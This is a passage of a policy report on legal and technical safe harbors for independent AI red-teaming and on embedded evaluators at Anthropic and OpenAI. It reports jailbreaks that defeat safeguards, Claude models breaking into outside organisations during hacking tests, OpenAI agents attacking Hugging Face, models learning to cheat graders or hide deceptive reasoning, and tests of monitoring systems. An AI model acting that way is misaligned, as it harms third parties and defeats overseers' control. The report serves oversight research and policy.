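In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service, stop if they came across other people's data, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

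The paper compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for acting against an account. The authors found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but the authors kept most details private to protect the researchers involved.

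OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a blog post about the paper, also noted that Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if people reported what they found, though it made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

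One objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. But the proposed legal safe harbor depends on what someone did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a person who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would get no protection. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions. If a user asks a model how to make a pathogen more infectious, the company has to decide immediately whether to cut them off, and it can restore a wrongly suspended researcher's account much more easily than it can take back instructions given to a terrorist.

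"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests two ways to handle this difficulty. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, taking responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep its normal enforcement but offer a fair appeal. Vetting gives both sides more protection, but testers again need someone's permission, even if not the developer's. The company could also weaken this option by working only with friendly universities.

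Klyman and colleagues went further and claimed that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. That is too strong. Testing may reveal little to a capable government, but a published jailbreak can help many people who could not have found it themselves.

In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which addressed what happens after someone finds a flaw. Researchers often did not know whom to tell, and a report to one developer did not help others whose models had the same flaw. The paper proposed a standard flaw report, modelled on those in software security. It would record the system and version tested, what the model did, how to reproduce it, which policy it violated and who might be harmed. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a report might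 also need evidence of how often the problem appears. The paper also called for developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws under a safe harbor, and for a shared centre to send each report to every company it affected.

### What companies and governments have adopted

Companies have been slow to adopt safe harbors. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that some companies liked the idea, but many legal teams were wary and several companies would not change their policies until a government made them. Eight months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

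In October 2024, researchers failed to win an exemption from section 1201 for research on harmful or undesirable outputs, including bias, sexual content and copyright infringement, but the reasoning behind the refusal partly helped them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner had supported an exemption. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended refusing it on the ground that section 1201 was not the obstacle to the research. The Register reasoned that someone who logs in with valid credentials does not circumvent an access control, even if they violate the terms of service. Most district courts had taken the same view.

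The obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms. As evidence, the Register quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions". They had made that point to argue for a technical safe harbor, but the Register used it to argue against a legal exemption.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the office's reasoning. On the paper's reading, researchers do not violate section 1201 merely by using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban or getting around a limit on how many requests they can send. A researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit could cite the ruling. But a court might disagree with the office, and breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security could still be illegal.

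The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had supported the exemption. According to the Federal Register (2024), it agreed that section 1201 would not apply to most of this research, but thought that some prompts might count as circumvention. It also accepted academics' statements that the law discouraged their work. The Librarian of Congress followed the Register of Copyrights' recommendation and suggested that Congress take up the subject. The next round is under way, and the first comments on proposed exemptions are due on 7 December 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*).

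In January, HackerOne (2026) announced standard safe harbor terms for AI, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them authorises good-faith research on its AI systems, agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties bring claims. The terms cover attempts to bypass safeguards and produce unintended outputs, which older safe harbors often left out. Companies must opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its traditional security safe harbor by default for new programs. Adopting the AI version does not expand the list of systems that people may test. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in the announcement, but does not say whether Anthropic or any other frontier developer has adopted the terms.

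Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it that month, protected people who tested its systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report. Testers could do only what was necessary to prove that the vulnerability existed. Anthropic supported their right to publish but asked to coordinate the timing. These rules are reasonable for reporting security vulnerabilities but fit other research badly. Someone measuring how often a model gives dangerous medical advice may need thousands of conversations, and the result may be a failure rate rather than a single vulnerability.

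The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further than most company policies. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to both kinds of safe harbor by promising not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results.

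The promise covers only evaluators who follow the developer's published disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. The procedure can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk.

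The undertaking appears in the part of the code that requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to released models. It seems to protect the evaluators who receive that access. People who open an account and start testing on their own may not be able to rely on it, although the 2024 proposal was mainly meant to protect them.

Governments elsewhere have started to consider protection in law, which would not depend on a company's goodwill. In August 2026, Latvia began taking comments on a safe harbor for security researchers. The United Kingdom is reforming its Computer Misuse Act, but according to *Running With Scissors*, the planned defence would cover only about 300 of 69,600 researchers.

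### Bounties that require secrecy

Developers often cite bug bounties as proof that they welcome outside testing, and bounties do give participants permission and pay. By April 2026, OpenAI had added a bounty for safety problems to its older one for security.

But some bounties require participants to give up the right to publish. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical risks. Participants had to apply or be invited, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI.

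It is reasonable to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, at least until the company has fixed it. A confidentiality agreement that also covers the findings is harder to justify, because it stops participants from telling the public that the safeguards failed, how long they took to defeat, or whether the fix worked. Participants who would have tested the public model anyway may have less freedom after signing. Researchers who want to publish therefore need to check the terms before joining, since a safe harbor that forbids lawsuits over testing may not protect them from being sued for breaking confidentiality.

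### What a safe harbor cannot reach

A safe harbor protects people who can already use a model, but it does not give anyone access to unreleased models or a company's internal systems. Even with a released model, researchers may need more than an account. Longpre and colleagues point out that rigorous tests often require a version that stays the same throughout the study, a copy without safety training for comparison, or the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. Researchers can get much of this from models with downloadable weights, which partly explains why so much independent research focused on Meta's Llama models.

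A company also cannot waive other people's claims. GitHub tells participants in its bug bounty that it cannot authorise them to test anyone else's systems and will not defend or compensate them if a third party sues. The same problem arises when one company develops a model and another runs a copy of it in its own product, because the developer may welcome tests that the other company has not agreed to.

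A developer's safe harbor does not bind third parties, and this limit is more serious when testing an agent, because the agent chooses some of its own actions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, through a misconfigured outside test environment. If an independent researcher had run those tests, Anthropic could have promised not to sue, restored the researcher's account and waived every restriction in its terms of service, but the three organisations could still have sued the researcher or called the police.

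The outcome of such a case is unclear. The CFAA requires intentional access, and a researcher who believed that the agent was in a sealed environment could argue that they never meant to access anyone's computer. But the affected organisation might instead claim that the researcher had been negligent in setting up the test. Unlike a large company, a doctoral student probably could not pay for the damage and the lawyers. Insurance or a legal defence fund might help. AI developers could also copy a smaller protection from GitHub, which shares the contents of a report affecting another company only after that company promises in writing not to take legal action against the researcher. This works when the company does not yet know about the flaw, but not when it has already discovered an intrusion.

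### Safeguards that testers cannot see

An independent test can also go wrong because the researcher isn't testing what they think they are. People use a commercial model through several layers of software, which may block a request before it reaches the model, add instructions to the request or remove part of the answer. Longpre and colleagues noted that when a request fails, outsiders often can't tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined or the website cut the answer short.

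Researchers can see an open refusal, but a silent safeguard may worsen the model's answer without notice, for instance by sending the request to a weaker model. Suppose a researcher gives a model fifty hacking tasks and it fails forty. If a safeguard silently limited the model on thirty of those failures, the researcher will publish a score that makes it look far less capable than it is. People who rely on that score will underestimate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguard. Comparisons between researchers' results are also unreliable, because a company may limit one researcher's account after suspicious requests but not another's.

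A technical safe harbor that only prevents account bans would not help a researcher whose results become meaningless because a hidden safeguard changed the model's answers. Critics raised this problem in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers have a reason to hide some safeguards, since an attacker who sees exactly when one takes effect can learn to avoid it. Anthropic could tell all users whenever a safeguard changes an answer, but that would also alert attackers. If it told only approved researchers, they would need the company's permission, which the safe harbor is meant to make unnecessary.

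## The companies' case for controlling access and publication

Someone who tests an unreleased model, or studies how a company supervises its AI agents, has to see things the company shows nobody else. Developers therefore want a say in who gets access, what testers see and what they publish.

The companies' reasons do not all justify the same amount of control. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses a kind of sabotage because the software never reads one type of log. The company has a good reason to keep the type of log out of the report, because an attacker could use that detail, but not to stop the evaluator from reporting the conclusion that the monitoring is inadequate.

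### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. One is that some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and of compute, the processing power that goes into a model. A rival could use the compute figures to estimate the cost of matching a model, and the training details to copy the method. AI companies are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, according to Reuters, so a leak could be expensive.

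Trade secret law gives companies another reason for caution. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it stops being one when it becomes public. A company that showed outsiders confidential information without a confidentiality agreement could find it harder to sue a competitor that later stole that information.

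Protecting a trade secret can justify cutting a number or the description of a method from a tester's report. It seldom justifies cutting more, because readers can learn that a model deceives its supervisors without learning how many chips were used to train it.

Anthropic's other reason is that some information would help malicious actors. Evaluators can collect a lot of it, including prompts that defeat a safeguard, exploits a model wrote, and answers about pathogens from a model without safeguards. Publishing these would harm the public, so evaluators have as much reason as the company to withhold them.

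A report's conclusion can be dangerous even if the report describes no method. For example, a report that amateurs can get past the safeguards of a model already on sale would encourage some of them to try. That could justify delaying publication while the company repairs the safeguards or withdraws the model, but not delaying it indefinitely, because the company could then keep the finding secret by never fixing the problem.

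### Mistakes by newcomers and frank discussion

Developers also worry that inexperienced evaluators will make mistakes. Embedded evaluation is new, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. A newcomer might mistake an abandoned experiment for the company's normal practice, or publish a low score without realising that a hidden safeguard had weakened the model's answers. The risk of such mistakes is a fair reason for the company to see a draft before publication.

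The risk of mistakes is a much weaker reason for letting the company approve the draft than for letting it comment. A company that spots a mistake can point it out and supply the missing evidence. If the evaluator still disagrees, the company can publish a rebuttal, as software vendors do when CERT/CC posts their statements. A right of approval would also let the company block a correct report, and the company could easily describe an unwelcome judgement about risk as an error.

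Companies also fear that employees will become guarded. People who expect to find their words in a public report may stop writing down their doubts, and then both the company and the evaluator could miss a problem. Legal privilege rests on a similar idea, that clients are more honest with a lawyer who cannot be forced to repeat what they said. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists legally privileged material among the things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, but embedded evaluation is too new to show whether they will. Either way, a report can omit names and quotations and still disclose that employees raised a concern and managers overruled it.

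### How OpenAI reviewed reports in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI said that its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that "we review and approve publications" for confidentiality and factual accuracy. By default it gave assessors models it intended to release, with deeper access when an evaluation needed it. Several organisations published reports after this review, including METR and the security company Irregular on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1, but readers cannot tell from these reports whether OpenAI refused to approve anything.

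The contracts gave OpenAI more power than those two purposes require. The publication clause already prohibits disclosing secrets, so its separate requirement of written approval matters most for papers that contain no secrets. The published wording does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. It also lets testers use their results, either because they keep that right or because OpenAI licenses it back to them, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the results. Another excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires, but the tester must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

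Companies' comments on a draft report can also go beyond protecting secrets and correcting errors. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand of the agents' logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information. After receiving its comments, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from exclusions they had identified. Some of these changes may have made the report fairer, but protecting secrets does not require changing a report's tone, and correcting errors rarely does.

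### What the companies promised and what they sought

In September 2026 both companies promised evaluators more freedom. Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI followed on 22 September with principles in which, according to Radar Digital, it gave evaluators editorial autonomy but also recognised the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property. Both promises are compatible with redaction, since a company can remove a number without editing the argument around it, but they are hard to reconcile with a right to approve a whole report.

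On 13 October, Reuters reported on the companies' efforts to control publication, citing two people familiar with the discussions who asked not to be named. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

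Reuters' sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether company employees should watch the embedded teams work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. But it confirmed that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

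OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can tell the public when it has made large cuts. Eleven months earlier, it had written that it approved publications. Either OpenAI had changed its policy, or it had been using its contractual power more narrowly than the wording allowed.

Stan and Radar Digital disagree about the contract terms that Reuters saw. Stan writes that one contract lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital writes that some contracts forbid this. A ban is more plausible because it matches the clauses OpenAI published in 2025 and the companies' other demands, but the disagreement remains unresolved.

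The approval right, which Anthropic confirmed, is the best-supported part of the Reuters report. The rest depends mostly on anonymous sources describing unfinished negotiations, in which companies often ask for more than they expect to get. Two days after the report appeared, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that contained no veto. Still, new firms probably have the least power to refuse an approval right, since they have no track record with the company and may badly want the work.

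### Would evaluators leak?

An evaluator may work with several competing developers, and someone who learns a training method at one company will still know it when working for the next. Company approval of reports does little to prevent this kind of leak, because an evaluator who wanted to help a rival would do it privately, so limits on access are more relevant.

A ban on working at two companies at once would restrict an individual little, since an employee could not normally work for both. It would do more harm if it covered whole organisations, because few have the necessary skills and part of their value comes from comparing companies, as METR did when it studied models at four developers in early 2026. Having a company employee watch the evaluators would make it harder to copy documents, but staff might speak less freely with a colleague listening, which would undermine the frankness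 that companies say they need.

Employees pose a similar risk. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* describes one such case. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been willing, at least in principle, to let a competitor test their systems. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to an agreement. But a rival that tests a model learns much less than an evaluator who can read the company's training plans.

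METR has detailed rules for keeping secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer "playful-panda lab". METR checks the backgrounds of new employees and trains them with mock questioning. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

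These rules restrict what evaluators say in public, even when no company has asked them to remove anything. METR tells staff to base comments about developers only on public information. It also tells them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as saying that no company's model is close to being able to do a particular task. This protects the developers' secrets, but it also keeps some informed judgements from the public.

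Outside attackers are a more serious problem than careless conversation. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, which began in March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the server's software, and a flaw in it disabled the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many tokens and often produce errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention and no spending limit.

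In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their credentials. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts made it possible to read unpublished data. Some sensitive results had got into the site's database by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data.

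METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but the incidents still support the companies' concern about access, because METR is an obvious target and had unknowingly exposed confidential results. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. A developer can reasonably require such measures before sharing an unreleased model, or have evaluators work only on company computers, as the METR team at Anthropic does. These precautions don't require control over what evaluators conclude. Other outsiders also put companies' secrets at risk. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) traces unauthorised use of that restricted Anthropic model to a chain of breaches in third-party tools.

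Evaluators can also lose control of the model they are testing. Besides the July break-ins from a misconfigured test environment, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all these cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so a developer has good reason to inspect an evaluator's test environment before supplying such a model.

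In some tests, the two sides can avoid sharing secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an AI auditing institute. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights went into a sealed part of Google's computers, which ran only code that both sides had approved. Neither side saw the other's material. AVERI then graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but the public did not get a safety score. The method can protect a model's weights and an evaluator's questions, but it does not determine who gets to read the results. It also would not help an evaluator who needs to examine a company's internal practices.

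### When the secret is the evidence

A person who knew about past dealings with the developers told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the developers consider crucial intellectual property. This overlap is the main objection to the companies' case, because removing a secret from a report may also remove the evidence for its conclusion.

A company could call its training methods a trade secret, but readers need to know what the training rewarded to judge some safety claims. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because the chain of thought shows no sign of deception. That evidence is much weaker if the company penalised the model during training for writing deceptive things there, because the model may have learned to hide its intentions. Similarly, METR puts developers' internal incidents in its most sensitive category, along with model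 architectures and release dates, although few things would help the public more in judging whether a company controls its models.

This overlap has already affected published reviews. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, it asked the company to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but could not publish the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of these reviews could not check all of the evidence.

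Developers can reply that they invite evaluators so that a trusted outsider can read the secret evidence and tell the public whether it supports the company's claims. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed whether the redactions were justified. This can work well, but only if the evaluator is free to publish an unfavourable conclusion, because otherwise readers still have to rely on the company's own claims.

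Sometimes an evaluator cannot report a finding without revealing confidential information. An evaluator who reports that an unreleased model can do a month of research without supervision warns the public but also tells competitors how far ahead the company is. The company could reasonably ask the evaluator to delay publication until the model is released. But if the company uses the model internally for several months first, the public would not get the warning when it mattered most.

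## The evaluators' case for access from inside the company

METR and Apollo Research think outsiders most need access to a model during the months when only its developer has it, because tests of the finished version come too late and show too little. By January 2025, METR was arguing that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Both organisations accept confidentiality and some redaction in exchange for earlier access, so their case depends on what that access lets them find and how much of it they can tell the public.

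### What tests of a finished model miss

Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to shape much of a model's behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program or another model, and if it gives high marks to an attempt that cheated, the model learns to cheat. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI showed that, as this training continues, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

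If a model behaves well, a tester who receives only the finished version can't easily tell whether such training removed a bad tendency or taught the model not to show it on tests. METR therefore wants evaluators to analyse whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Cotra similarly worries that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

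Evaluators also learn little about the company's procedures from testing a finished model. After Rein's work at Anthropic, a similar exercise took place at OpenAI. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

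The two exercises show that testers with inside access can find real problems. They are weaker evidence that the testers had to be outsiders, since either company could have given its own staff three weeks to attack the same systems. Still, the companies apparently had not found these weaknesses, even though they could have looked for them.

Inside access also helps evaluators assess models that recognise tests, because a company's records of ordinary work show what its agents did outside tests. A model might still behave well because it suspects that someone reads the records, but evaluators can study far more real situations this way than anyone could stage.

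### What each kind of access adds

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would secretly weaken the software its developer uses to monitor it. With an ordinary account, the evaluator can give the model some monitoring software to edit and check the result for sabotage. This tests the model as customers get it, with all the developer's safeguards in place. But a clean result could mean that the model is trustworthy, that it lacks the skill, that it recognised the exercise, or that a filter intervened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested models through a remote interface, even when they had access before release.

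An unfiltered model, which lacks the usual refusals and blocks, helps the evaluator tell whether a model can't do something or is only stopped by its safeguards. If the unfiltered model can't plant a hidden flaw even when asked, the danger is probably small for now. If it can, the evaluator knows how much depends on the safeguards, but not whether the ordinary version would ever plant one unprompted.

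The model's reasoning text may show whether it planned the flaw, made a mistake, or changed its behavior because it suspected a test. This evidence is only useful if the text accurately reflects why the model acted as it did, which is hard to judge without knowing what happened in training.

Training checkpoints and data provide that history. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes "training-run assessments", in which an outsider examines intermediate versions of a model, the tasks it was trained on, transcripts of its attempts, the scores it received and the example answers it learned from. The outsider also looks at how the developer responded to warning signs. If an early checkpoint sabotages the monitoring software and a later one doesn't, the evaluator can look for what changed in between. The improvement would be reassuring if training had rewarded careful, honest work, but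 worrying if it had only penalised the model for writing about sabotage.

An evaluator needs internal records to learn what the model has done in real use. Incident reports, monitoring alerts and logs of agents' work can show whether any copy of the model has tampered with the company's software, whether the monitor detected it, and whether anyone read the alert. Before METR had a team inside Anthropic, the company gave it unredacted internal documents for its 2025 review, and in 2026 METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report METR was assessing. But an evaluator who sees only the documents a company hands over can't know what is missing.

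Employees can help fill such gaps. They can explain why someone closed an alert without investigating, say whether their colleagues follow a written procedure, and mention records the evaluator didn't know to ask for. METR interviewed key Anthropic employees for its 2025 review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also attend meetings, watch demonstrations and use the company's messaging channels.

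The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how incomplete access limits outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research had the agents' logs, but Charnock and colleagues report that the two organizations could not query the model involved or directly access relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They therefore could not test whether the model would act the same way again in a similar situation. They also had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

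Charnock and colleagues think it is better for evaluators to work on site than for the company to send them all of this, for two reasons. Evaluators can follow up a surprising finding immediately because the people and systems concerned are close at hand, and they can study sensitive systems without copies leaving the company. The drawbacks are the risk to trade secrets and the demand on employees' time, which Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing with standard contracts and a company liaison for each team.

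After Anthropic gave METR employees access to its internal AI tools, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that access is of little use to evaluators who lack the skill to use it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Solaiman also wanted tests that others can repeat. That is difficult for embedded evaluators, because other researchers can't rerun a test on a model they can't access.

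### The conditions evaluators asked for

Six days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, and before either company had announced any terms, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make embedded evaluation credible. More than a hundred people signed this open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Employees of Transluce, METR and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity. The letter has five conditions:

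- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
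- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits and can count on keeping their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses more on what evaluators should do once inside. It proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the outcome. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings barely affect decisions about development.

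A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting human control; strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so; it never tried to do so during internal use; and if it had reasoned about doing so, someone would have detected that reasoning.

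The claims support each other. For example, a clean record of internal use means little if nobody would have noticed the reasoning behind an attempt. But they differ in how far an outsider can verify them. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that a model never tried to subvert its developer, but proving it would require complete records and a reliable way to search them. Cotra warns that no one has settled methods for measuring these risks, so evaluators can often honestly report only that a claim has not been disproved.

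In an approach published on 14 October, METR proposed assessing three subjects inside a developer: misalignment, including the company's record of internal incidents; control, meaning whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught; and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. METR also asked for the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This is a smaller demand than the forum's, because it makes redactions visible without limiting what a company may remove.

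Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research institute GovAI, also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They say a company should tell the evaluator why it refuses a request for access. After each report, the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to carry them out.

### What Anthropic agreed to

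Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with nearly the same access to its tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is close to the standard in the forum's letter, which also compares evaluators with employees who do similar work.

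Anthropic has no veto over the team's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can require redactions, and METR can tell readers whether these affected its findings. Anthropic presents its power to redact as narrow, but METR wrote in its November assessment that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". Most of what an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the power covers almost all the evidence, even if Anthropic intends to use it sparingly. In that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but not METR's highest-level conclusions.

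Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, but it gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. It also keeps the right, described earlier, to approve reports by new firms. "Independent evaluation" at Anthropic can therefore mean quite different things. If METR's reports don't mention a problem, readers have some reason to think METR didn't find it, but they have less reason to assume this of an evaluator whose report the company could have blocked.

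### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each agreement covers a defined subject, and OpenAI provides the access it thinks that subject needs. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has a narrower role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR chooses what to investigate within that run, and it can test the relevant checkpoints and read training transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

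Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Under the terms Transluce has published, its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

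If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report, so a manager who removes an embarrassing passage from the public version can't keep it from the board members responsible for safety.

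Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI was getting the help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much of an independent check.

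### Apollo's terms on redaction and employees

Apollo Research has the most closely defined publication rights of the four. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four safety claims it proposed in October. In the first stage, they will get selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes OpenAI made to the training, and they will be able to talk to researchers. They will publish one report on whether training rewarded subversion and another on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning.

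According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". If Apollo found that a grader had rewarded a model for switching off a monitor, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the grader because it might help a competitor, but could not object to the finding merely because it made OpenAI look careless.

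The clause limits OpenAI's reasons for redacting material but doesn't limit the effects of a redaction. Confidential information includes the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and a damaging finding about training will usually rest on confidential evidence. OpenAI could want to remove that evidence both because it is confidential and because it is damaging, and cite only confidentiality. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, if OpenAI removed the description of the grader, Apollo could tell readers that they can't check the finding.

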